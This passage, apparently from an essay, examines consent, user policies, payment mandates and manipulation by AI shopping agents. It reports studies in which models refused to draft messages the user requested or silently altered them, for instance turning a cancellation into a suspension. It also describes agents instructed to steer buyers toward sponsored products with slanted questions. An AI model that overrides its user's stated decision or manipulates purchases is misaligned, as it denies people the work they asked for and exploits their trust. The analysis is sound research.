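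An agent may also need to learn separately in each domain when it can buy without asking. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on clothing or hotels was 83% to 91% accurate in that domain but only 31% to 32% accurate in the other. The agent might therefore learn little about booking a room from thirty judgments about shoes. The user would have to supply more judgments, although the agent could collect some from ordinary confirmations.

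#### A written policy card

The researchers turned the boundary learned for each person into a short list of conditions, such as confirming first when an item is non-returnable, and added the list to the model's instructions. All sixteen models improved. The table shows the share of unauthorised cases in which some of these models still bought.

| Model | Without a card | With a card |
|---|---|---|
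| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

With the cards, models also missed 36% of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15%. The researchers had derived each card from the same cases they used in this test, so the result shows how well models follow a suitable policy, but not whether that policy would suit the person's next purchase.

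Shimizu and colleagues suggest using the evidence check for everyone and adding a personal line. That seems sensible, since the check requires no knowledge of the user and the card covers factors that the check leaves out. The user can also read the card and object to it, which isn't possible with a hidden statistical model.

### Rules that users write themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared letting users write their own policy with two alternatives. The study had 113 participants, all US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, errands and an airport trip. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

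One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in the last group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

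The rule-writers had the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved everything and 54% in the group with model review. After adjustment, the gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points, but the smaller one was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but writing them took time, and the total time saved was too small to be statistically reliable.

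The rules gave little protection because most of them only required the agent to ask, and participants tended to agree when it did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. The table shows approval rates for some of these actions.

| Action beyond the task | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
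|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column partly reflects a selection effect. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so only the more permissive people answered them. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 40% figure includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group to increase its size. Among participants who were randomly assigned at the start, the gap with the group that approved everything was slightly larger, at 25 points.

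Yan calls all seven extra actions overreach because they went beyond the assigned task. If we define overreach by the user's permission, an action that the user knowingly approves doesn't count, such as a lounge pass that a traveller considers and decides is worth $25. Some of the 133 approvals were probably of this kind, and others may have been careless. Before the simulated day began, participants had said which of these actions the agent should never take. Their rules later sent them such an action for approval 56 times, and they approved it 24 times. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked through a simulation in which they had nothing at stake.

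Participants felt highly in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a design protects the user. The broad categories may have encouraged people to choose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride they needed, while an "allow" rule would have let through the lounge pass. Yet two thirds also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked only unnecessary actions, though they couldn't know that when they wrote the rule.

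Yan suggests that the agent propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person, based on what the user keeps approving. The user would still have to confirm each rule, but would be deciding about a familiar case.

### How a payment records permission

A shop or bank that needs to know whether a customer agreed to a purchase can't rely on a rule in an app's settings. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give them a record. The protocol uses mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. In the first version, according to BlockEden.xyz (2025), an Intent Mandate held the user's conditions for a future purchase, and a Cart Mandate held the final items the user had approved.

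In April 2026, Google replaced this arrangement with version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the record into a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, with conditions that a future purchase must meet, or closed, which ties it to one specific checkout. An open Checkout Mandate does roughly what the Intent Mandate did, and a closed one replaces the Cart Mandate.

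If the user is present, they see the final checkout and approve it directly. The open form matters when they're away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", which works as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The user confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen that runs ordinary code with no language model involved.
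2. The user's approval creates signed open mandates with the conditions, such as the exact shoe, the permitted shops and the price range. The mandates also name the agent's own digital key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. When the price falls, the shop signs a checkout. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout and sends them along with the open ones.
4. The shop checks the goods against the conditions, and the payment companies check the amount. If anything doesn't match, they reject the purchase. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can also make the user come back and confirm.

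The mandate is a much better record than a saved card number, and if the user has set limits on price and shop, it stops an agent that misreads a price or is fooled by a fake shop. But the standard conditions cover only the shop, the items, the amount, the payment method, the date and how often the agent may buy, not return terms or evidence that a shoe suits wide feet. If the shop changes the sneakers from 30-day returns to final sale, the mandate remains valid. The protocol enforces a price ceiling, which the models in Shimizu and colleagues' test almost never broke, but it has no standard condition for missing evidence or final sales, which the models handled badly.

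Developers can add new types of condition if they specify exactly how to check them. A condition about returns should be easy to write, but one about evidence would be harder, because the protocol requires ordinary code to check conditions, and such code can't judge whether three reviews are enough to answer a question about width.

The agent also drafts the mandate that the user signs, and the specification leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants. The signature proves that the user approved the conditions, but not that they were the right ones or that the user noticed that the list of acceptable shoes included a pair they had never seen. In a dispute, the mandates can serve as evidence of what each party saw, but the specification doesn't settle who should bear the loss. Mandates also don't cover everything an agent does on an errand, and they wouldn't have stopped Muse from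 giving Matt Robb's address to a buyer.

Adoption is at an early stage. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for connecting agents with shops, uses AP2 mandates only if the business and the agent's platform both support them. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for feedback. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised, which is information they don't routinely exchange today.

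### Whether permission given in advance is still consent

Suppose the shopper signs an open mandate for the sneakers at under $100, and three weeks later the price drops to $95. The agent buys them. She agreed to this, so it doesn't matter that she was asleep at the time. If the shop has also made the sale final, or she bought another pair last weekend and forgot about the mandate, the conditions are still met and the payment goes through, but it is less clear whether she has consented.

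One could argue that she has, because anyone who gives an instruction in advance accepts the risk that circumstances will change. An investor who places an order to buy a share at $50 can't cancel the trade afterwards on the grounds that the company published bad news that morning. Advance permission would also be much less useful if every change suspended it, since an agent that had to wake its user about a change in the seating plan could lose the concert tickets.

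But the investor chose a market where everyone understands that rule. A shopper who names a price has usually thought about the price and taken the rest for granted. It seems more reasonable to treat her permission as covering changes she foresaw or wouldn't care about, and as lapsing when something she relied on turns out to be false. If the page listed 30-day returns when she signed and the shoes are now final sale, the agent can see that the terms have changed and should ask her before buying, unless she has said she'd take the shoes anyway.

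The agent can't see everything that has changed, such as a pair of shoes the shopper bought with cash. An expiry date offers some protection, and AP2 recommends setting the earliest one the task allows. One sample mandate in the documentation lasts an hour. That suits tickets that go on sale at noon, but waiting for a discount can take weeks. The shopper then has to choose between a long mandate that she may forget and short ones that she has to keep renewing, which brings back the interruptions she wanted to avoid.

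Experience with the agent can also change what a user would permit. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code on its own but starts reviewing those edits after repeated errors. An agent that kept editing on its own would be relying on permission the developer had already withdrawn, even if nobody had updated the settings.

A more basic problem with a learned line is that it only predicts that the user would say yes, and even an accurate prediction isn't consent. A friend could correctly predict that I'd lend them my car, but they'd still have to ask. The agent can legitimately use the prediction to guide a purchase if the user has agreed to this and can inspect and correct the prediction. Unlike a score computed from last year's orders, a policy card that the user has read and approved comes close to meeting these conditions.

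### When the user's history overrides the request

An agent with a long memory may also hold users to choices they have since abandoned. Yang (2026) tested this with six models in *When History Overrides Intent*. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing with each model the decision to remove a senior employee, Alex, then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation. For example, the executive defended the removal throughout, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back.

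The models failed to provide the message in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided it in four of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Of the 197 messages provided, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, mostly added apologies or a softer tone. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they provided a message every time, so the earlier conversation had caused the failures.

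In another scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

People often send a message that an assistant has drafted, even when it differs from what they asked for. In Yang's experiment, 360 participants worked with an assistant on a letter supporting a startup. After the startup's lead investor withdrew $6,000, the participants decided to withdraw completely and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Many may have read it and decided that a suspension was better, but 11 of the 45 still reported that they wanted to cancel. For at least those 11, being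 able to approve the final text didn't ensure that their decision took effect.

These tests concern letters about important decisions, and Yang scripted the assistant's replies in the human experiment, so they don't measure how often a shopping agent would do the same. But suppose a user who has bought leather boots for ten years asks for a vegan pair. An agent that treats the request as a lapse might fill the cart with the usual brand, and a user who trusts it might approve the order without checking the material. The user's history is useful evidence when a request is vague, but this one is clear, so the agent can mention the conflict once and should then look for vegan boots.

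An earlier request sometimes deserves priority over a current one. In one of the public reports that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The recovering smoker who tells an agent never to buy cigarettes wants the same kind of help. Both users deliberately set a rule to bind themselves in later moments of weakness, whereas Yang's models inferred a commitment from the conversation and enforced it without being asked.

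Users need a way to change even the rules they set deliberately. A smoker who has told the agent not to buy cigarettes may later have a good reason to, such as buying a carton for a neighbour who can't leave the house. If the agent lifts the ban on request, the rule won't help when the smoker has a craving, but if it never lifts the ban, it has taken control of the user's money. The smoker could decide how the rule can be changed when setting it, for instance by choosing a 24-hour delay before any change takes effect.

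## Whether manipulation must be hidden from the user

A user's approval means little if the agent manipulated them into giving it. But an agent can't avoid influencing its user, because it has to describe some products before others and leave some details out. So we need a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence. A common proposal is that manipulation must be hidden, which suggests that an agent does nothing wrong as long as its user can see what it is doing.

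Four examples help to test this. In each, the agent's developer earns more if the user goes along.

- The agent tells the headphones buyer that the price of the $190 pair will rise in ten minutes, which is false.
- It accurately describes how much engine noise that pair removes, but doesn't mention how heavy it is.
- It adds a $15 protection plan to the cart. The plan has its own line, and the buyer can remove it with one tap.
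- When the buyer decides to cancel their subscription to the agent, it asks how they could leave after everything it has done for them.

### The main accounts

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

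Very little counts as manipulation if it has to bypass reasoning entirely. Subliminal advertising would count if it worked as people imagine, but a buyer who hears a false deadline or a plea still thinks about what to do. A definition that includes any non-rational influence covers too much, even dressing up for a job interview. On Massimo Renzo's intermediate view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their own reasons. A false deadline does this, though philosophers would still have to agree on which reasons matter.

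The hidden-influence account also involves bypassing, in this case of the target's awareness. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* as a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that the target "couldn't easily become aware of" the influence. People who give in to persuasion or coercion know why they acted, while people who discover that someone manipulated them feel "played". The headphones buyer can see the countdown but can't tell that it is false, so the influence is hidden.

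Robert Noggle's 1996 trickery account compares manipulation to moving psychological levers away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. In this version, the ideals are the manipulator's own, so a salesperson who sincerely thinks a product's quietness matters more than its weight isn't manipulating anyone by talking only about quietness.

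The pressure account starts from cases like one Faden, Beauchamp and King described in 1986. A patient isn't convinced that a drug is right for them but takes it to avoid upsetting the doctor. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced them. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite pressure and trickery by defining manipulation as influence that works through a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's better judgment.

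In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that an influencer manipulates someone when they choose a method of getting that person to do something without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do it. A developer who tries a hundred farewell messages and keeps whichever one retains the most subscribers is choosing a message without caring whether it reveals any such reasons.

Sunstein (2025) takes a view close to the first group's. In *Defining Manipulation*, he describes manipulation as influence that fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", though he doesn't expect this to capture every case. Several of his introductory examples resemble what an agent might do. In one, a hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night without mentioning $90 in nightly fees. In another, a father who wants a visit reminds his adult child how long he spent raising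 them.

The table applies the definitions to the four examples, which these philosophers did not discuss in this form.

| Account | False deadline | One-sided pitch | Added plan | Open plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No | Only if the buyer overlooks it | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | If it passes for neutral advice | If the buyer is likely to miss it or its purpose | No |
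| Trickery | Yes | If it is meant to make quiet seem more important than it is | If it is meant to look necessary | If it is meant to cause undeserved guilt |
| Pressure | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Careless influence | Yes | If the agent uses it only because it sells | Usually | Yes |
| Sunstein | Yes | If the missing fact is crucial | If the buyer gets no real chance to consider it | Probably |

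Klenk and Sunstein use the word "manipulation" neutrally and ask separately whether a given case is wrong, so a "yes" in the last two rows doesn't by itself mean the assistant did something wrong. Klenk, for example, thinks that parents often manipulate young children and that this may be justified.

Whether the one-sided pitch is manipulative can depend on facts outside the transcript. Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits need not be manipulating anyone, even if the marketer doesn't care about the readers' goals. But a politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment only because they win votes is a manipulator. The difference is whether they chose the method because it reveals reasons or merely because it works. Two agents could therefore say the same thing about engine noise, and only one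 would be manipulating the buyer. Developers can partly check for this by testing whether an agent stops using a sales line when the line is no longer informative.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Shlomo Cohen argues that it has typical features, such as exploiting weaknesses and not being transparent, but that no set of them is both necessary and sufficient. On this view, hiding an influence can make it more manipulative, but an open influence may be manipulative too. The accounts disagree most about the plea, the example where the user can see what the agent is doing.

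### Nudges

The added plan raises a question that philosophers have debated since Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of a nudge. A nudge predictably changes people's choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, and so is putting one pair of headphones at the top of a shortlist.

Defenders of nudges point out that choices have to be presented in some way. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% fatality rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the idea that this excuses deliberate nudging. Jones can't help bumping into people on a packed subway car, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival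 for a job out of the door to make him late for the interview. Likewise, an agent recommending headphones has to list some pair first, but it doesn't have to be the pair that pays the highest commission.

Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By this definition, nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because people understand why they are there and can use them in their reasoning. The cafeteria arrangement plausibly is, even though it is good for people. A true statement can also be manipulative. Minnesota correctly told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, but its purpose in telling them may have been hidden. Sunstein agrees that some nudges are manipulative but thinks most aren't, and some philosophers argue that a manipulative nudge can still be justified.

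An agent can learn that one buyer gives in to discounts and another to flattery, whereas a cafeteria shows everyone the same salad. Susser and colleagues borrow Karen Yeung's term "hypernudging" for influence that adapts to individuals. They think manipulation can happen without such targeting, but they worry more about targeted manipulation because it is harder to resist. The same $15 plan would be more troubling if the agent added it only for buyers who rarely check their carts.

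### Influence that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues also think that influence is manipulative only if the influencer intends it to be hidden. This condition is hard to apply to AI agents. For example, a developer might instruct a system to retain subscribers, and the system might learn by trial and error that making them feel guilty works, without anyone having chosen that tactic.

The buyer faces the same message whether or not a person thought of it, which is a reason not to say that the system isn't manipulating anyone, or does so only in a looser sense. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, which sets out Klenk's view, avoids the problem by focusing on the function a design serves, since a website can serve a function that no individual intended. We could also blame the developer for not taking enough care. That seems fair when the developer rewards the system for retaining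 users, because such a system may predictably find ways to make leaving unpleasant.

### The claim that knowledge makes the difference

The idea that an agent empowers users who know what it is doing, and harms those who don't, needs more than a definition of manipulation. We can state the argument for it as follows:

1. An agent empowers a user only by serving ends the user accepts.
2. A user can accept only what they know of.
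3. So what the user knows separates empowering from harmful conduct.

The first premise fits the idea that empowering people means leaving them better able to reach their own goals. The second is appealing because people cannot agree to a commission they don't know about.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show at most that empowerment requires some knowledge. Knowledge would separate good conduct from bad only if it were also sufficient for empowerment, and people can know about something without accepting it. Also, the first premise is about ends, such as a quiet journey at a fair price, while the second covers everything the agent does. People often accept an end and leave the means to someone else.

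### Users who never look

Ines has never opened her agent's records, so she doesn't know which shops it compares or how it works out that the house is low on detergent. But she knows that she has a standing order, what it is for and how to cancel it. She can accept the arrangement without knowing every step, as she could if she hired an accountant.

The account of autonomy that goes with the hidden-influence view supports Ines. Susser and colleagues think people must be able, in principle, to reflect on and endorse their reasons for acting, but needn't do so every time. Premise 2 is therefore plausible only in a weaker form, in which a user can accept both what they know of and what falls within an arrangement they understand and could look into.

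Klenk mentions a nurse who assists in an operation on you. You may not notice what the nurse does, but the nurse isn't hiding it or manipulating you. Much the same is true of an agent that quietly removes counterfeit headphones from its search results. Hardly any buyer would mind, even though the filter affects their decision. The agent example therefore avoids a possible objection to Klenk's, that the nurse affects your body and not your decisions and so was never a problem for the hidden-influence account.

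Suppose instead that the surgeon uses a more expensive implant because the manufacturer pays him to. The patient notices just as much as before, but this time they never agreed to what the surgeon is doing, and he can expect them to object.

Susser and colleagues discuss a harder example. You love martinis but worry about gaining weight, and you agree that you shouldn't drink tonight. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because your friends secretly inserted themselves into your decision, even though you made the choice you thought best. An agent that removed biscuits from a dieter's search results without telling them would do something similar. Like the nurse, the friends help without your noticing, but their plan works only if you don't realise they have one.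 Many people would forgive them, which suggests that hidden help can be objectionable without being very harmful.

### People who can see what is happening

Other examples count against the conclusion directly. In one by Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In one by Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he is open about hoping she will relapse. She does, her work suffers, and he gets the job.

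Klenk uses both examples against the hidden-influence account and adds others from online life. In one, Zaire works in marketing and knows exactly why she sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, but the ads still make her doubt herself. Klenk also cites Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them.

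A parallel to Gorin's example would be an agent that tells the recovering smoker it earns a commission on cigarettes, then puts a carton at the top of every grocery list. She knows what the agent is doing and why, and she may still start smoking again.

An agent can also change the user's situation rather than their thinking. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses Joel Rudinow's example of a man whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit. He tells the admitting officer that he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the clinic has to take him. He does, the police bring him back, and the clinic admits him, even though the officer knew the plan from the start. A shopping agent could similarly delay until only the $190 headphones can arrive before the buyer's trip. Explaining the delay afterwards wouldn't get a cheaper pair to the buyer in time.

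Klenk also argues, without relying on our reactions to examples, that manipulation need not be hidden. Suppose a car salesperson appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If successful manipulation has to be hidden, this isn't manipulation, although the salesperson behaved just as they would have with a more gullible buyer. The view that manipulation must be hidden also seems to make victims partly responsible for failing to spot the trick, and it may encourage governments to educate the public when they should restrain manipulators.

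### How defenders of the hidden-influence account reply

Susser and colleagues deny that the open cases are manipulation. They argue that if Gorin's recovering alcoholic couldn't resist, her colleague coerced her, and if she could resist but didn't, she acted on bad reasons. Either way, they say, she knew about the influence and could take it into account, so the decision was still hers. Calling the first case coercion is a stretch, since nobody threatened her. Even if the reply preserves their definition, it doesn't support the claim about knowledge, because the colleague's conduct harmed her even though she knew what he was doing.

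In the companion paper, Susser and colleagues suggest a second reply, that people who openly tempt or guilt others have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. This fits the salesperson whom the buyer sees through, but not Gorin's colleague, who never tried to hide anything. Susser and colleagues also recommend judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could then object to a false countdown without proving that it fooled any particular buyer.

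Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield argue that the manipulator's intent is covert, even when the influence is not. This explains some versions of the plea well. An agent that says it is only thinking of the user's welfare, when its developer trained it to retain subscribers, misrepresents its purpose. It may also suggest that leaving would hurt its feelings, which is deceptive if it has none. But when a teenager nags for a new phone, the intention is obvious. Whitfield replies that a manipulator only needs to be able to plausibly deny the intention, but nagging doesn't seem to depend on that either.

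Susser and colleagues' most useful reply clarifies the phrase "couldn't easily become aware of". Sunstein had asked what exactly an influencer must reveal, and whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that reliable assumptions are enough, and smokers can tell roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

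This explains why Ines doesn't need to inspect her agent. She assumes it compares prices for her benefit, and she can safely rely on that as long as it is true. The word "easily" still needs a standard, because a lawyer might find a commission on page 40 of the terms of service while almost nobody else would. The reply also doesn't address Janice's case, because she already understood what her father was doing.

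### What there is to know

Someone who "knows what the agent is doing" might know that it is acting, what it chose and rejected, how it influences them, or whose interests it serves. A user can easily know one of these without knowing the others. The headphones buyer, for example, knew about the commission but not about the missing pair.

#### That the agent is acting

Users need to actually know about the task they have delegated and any step that commits or exposes them in unexpected ways. Any record Muse kept of the pickup it had arranged didn't help Matt Robb, because he didn't know there was anything to look up. For routine steps, an accessible record is enough. Ines needs to know the standing order exists, but not that the agent checked four shops on Tuesday.

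This knowledge is useful even to someone who can't refuse. A tenant may have no say when the landlord's agent schedules a repair, but can still tidy up and keep the dog out of the way. Being able to prepare for the repair doesn't mean the tenant accepts it.

#### What the agent chose and rejected

When an agent shops for a user, it can usually leave the list of products it rejected available for them to check, since few people want to read about 400 headphones. But it needs to tell the user when it rejected something for a reason they wouldn't guess or share, such as a shop's refusal to pay commission. A buyer who has no reason to suspect this is unlikely to look for it in a list three menus away.

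If users have no alternative, they can use the information mainly to complain. An employee who must book through the company's travel agent may learn that it skipped a cheaper direct flight. She can ask for an exception, but if the company refuses, she still has to take the connecting flight.

#### How the agent influences the user

Requiring users to know about every influence would be unreasonable, because people never fully know why they choose what they do. Their ordinary assumptions are enough when those are correct. Most buyers assume that the first item on a list gets more attention, but not that an agent has noticed they spend more when tired and saves its proposals for late at night. The agent would have to tell them about this or, better, stop doing it.

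Even people who know they are being manipulated may not be protected. Susser and colleagues write that telling people about the manipulation isn't enough to neutralise its effect. People would also have to know who is manipulating them, how and why. A notice has to leave out much of this to avoid overwhelming the reader. Experiments are needed to test how well such notices work, but Zaire's example shows that someone can understand a technique without being able to resist it. Her expertise does little to protect her if she can't avoid the ads.

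A disclosure can also be manipulative. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that this happens when the people disclosing something don't care whether it helps others see their reasons. An agent might announce its commission in a warm, confiding tone because that tone made buyers trust its recommendations more in tests.

#### Whose interests the agent serves

Users need to actually know about a conflict of interest before they rely on the agent's advice, because they can't detect it from the advice itself. A sincere recommendation of the $190 headphones may be identical to a paid one. Users naturally assume that the agent serves only them. If it does, they don't need to check, though they should be able to. Researchers can test whether developers disclose such conflicts, but a user in the middle of a purchase can't.

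Openness may do little to help someone without alternatives, as with credit scores. More than 90% of US lenders use the FICO algorithm to judge borrowers, and the kinds of data it considers are public. According to Klenk, Wang argues in *Transparency as Manipulation* (2022) that this openness leads people to see the score's standards as natural and necessary, so they pay on time and become more profitable for lenders without asking whether the system is fair. Wang calls this manipulation when one side has much more power. Klenk replies that adopting norms is a normal human trait and not obviously a weakness that someone exploits, and that the empirical side of the argument is still open.

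Wang's example matters even if Klenk is right about what "manipulation" means. A borrower who learns that credit scores exist to serve lenders still needs a loan. Similarly, someone whose bank offers help only through its own agent can be sceptical of the agent's advice but can't choose an agent that serves different interests.

### The strongest version of the claim

The counterexamples don't refute a narrower claim, that an agent doesn't empower its user when it relies on the user not knowing something that would, on reflection, lead them to refuse. If the developer could foresee that refusal, the user must actually know this information beforehand. Otherwise, it is enough that they could find it out without much effort.

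Ines's standing order and the counterfeit filter both pass this test. The false deadline fails because it works only on people who don't know it is false. The one-sided pitch fails if this buyer would have minded the weight, and the protection plan fails if the developer is counting on people not to notice it.

The words "on reflection" are necessary because people sometimes refuse for reasons they wouldn't stand by. In the experiment by Schrift and colleagues, people who believed that a program could predict their choices picked options they liked less. An agent that keeps quiet about a correct prediction isn't exploiting anyone's ignorance in a worrying way. But the same words also give developers an excuse, because they can always say that users would have agreed if they had thought about it. A developer who believes this could tell a sample of users what the agent withheld and see how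 many object.

An agent can also pass the test and still treat its user badly. The guilt-inducing plea and the carton at the top of the smoker's list hide nothing, so the objection to them has to be that they target a weakness or make it harder to say no. *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) proposes that the law begin by banning the most egregious practices, because a general right against manipulation may be too vague and too broad. Such a ban could protect the smoker where another disclosure can't, since she already knows everything the agent could tell her.

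## How an agent can steer through what it asks, shows and buys

An agent can steer its user towards a particular product with an ordinary question, an accurate comparison or a purchase that meets every condition the user set. These are harder to recognise as sales tactics than false deadlines or guilt-inducing pleas. Whoever chooses the question decides which of the user's preferences will affect the choice, even though asking looks like the most respectful of the three methods because the user supplies the answer.

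The agent may steer the user, perhaps because its developer earns a commission. A shop or seller may also steer the agent, which then buys the wrong thing while trying to help. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* compares an agent supplied by the platform to rented bowling shoes, which are convenient but belong to the bowling alley. Such an agent has strong incentives to put the platform first. An agent the user brings from elsewhere has less reason to favour the shop, but the shop still has an incentive to influence it.

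### Questions that favour one product

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, A priced at 103 and B at 114. The agent asks one question: "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The table shows each pair's score out of 10 for each feature and how much two users care about that feature. The example doesn't name the feature that the question leaves out, so "sound quality" is a label added here.

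| Feature | A's score | B's score | First user's weight | Second user's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality | 9 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both users truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender picks B for both. To see who benefits, Li multiplies each score (as a fraction of 10) by the user's weight, adds the results and subtracts 1/400 for each unit of price above the cheaper pair. For the first user, A is worth

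0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.76

and B only 0.525. For the second user, A is worth 0.53 and B about 0.80. The same honest answer therefore leads one user to the better pair and the other to the worse one. The question favours B because it sets B's best feature against one on which the pairs are equal. Asking about sound quality and comfort would have told the two users apart.

Li then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol write questions under three instructions. A separate recommender, which had no information about which product was sponsored, chose a product based on the user's answer. After neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 test cases. When Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product but instructed it to remain helpful, every choice stayed the same. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit its rival's,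 the figure rose to 70%. Twelve cases turned out worse for the user than with neutral questions, and none turned out better.

This is a small synthetic test by one author. Li invented the users' preferences, and every product category follows the same template of two products and three features. The test had no human shoppers, unlike an experiment in which a persuasive chatbot sold more sponsored titles to e-book buyers. The model was also explicitly ordered to ask the harmful questions, so the test shows that this kind of steering is possible, not that shopping agents do it. The mild instruction had no effect, which is somewhat reassuring, but Li tested only one model and one wording.

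Slanted questions can steer choices even when the recommender is unbiased. When Li replaced the language model with a simple statistical program that was neutral toward sponsors, the slanted questions raised sponsored choices by the same 30 points. Both recommenders made reasonable recommendations given the information they received.

An outside auditor would struggle to detect the harm from a single conversation. In 20 of the slanted conversations, a language model judge rated every recommendation as consistent with the user's answer, including five in which the user lost out noticeably. But it also judged that none of the 20 questions covered the main trade-off between the products. An auditor with the product data can therefore spot a one-sided question, but can't tell whether it harmed a real user without knowing what that user cares about.

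Test shoppers with preferences fixed in advance would avoid this problem, as long as the agent treats new accounts like old ones. Asking a second, neutral question also removed almost all of the loss in Li's test. Such a question is easy to add, but a platform that profits from the first question may not want to ask another.

### Questions for sale

A seller could also pay for the question an assistant asks the user before it shows an advertisement. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) work out how an auction might choose that question.

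In their example, a user who asks about running shoes is equally likely to be an experienced trail runner, a beginner on trails, an experienced road runner or a beginner on roads. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Its ad would succeed with 90% of experienced trail runners, 30% of beginners on trails and nobody else. The other sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30. Its ad would succeed with 80% of beginners on roads, 40% of experienced road runners and no trail runners.

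The assistant can show one of two suggestions for the user to click:

- **"I am looking for trail running shoes."** Half of users click, and showing them the trail ad is worth 0.6 × $50 = $30 on average. Showing the road ad to the others is worth 0.6 × $30 = $18. The average over all users is $24.
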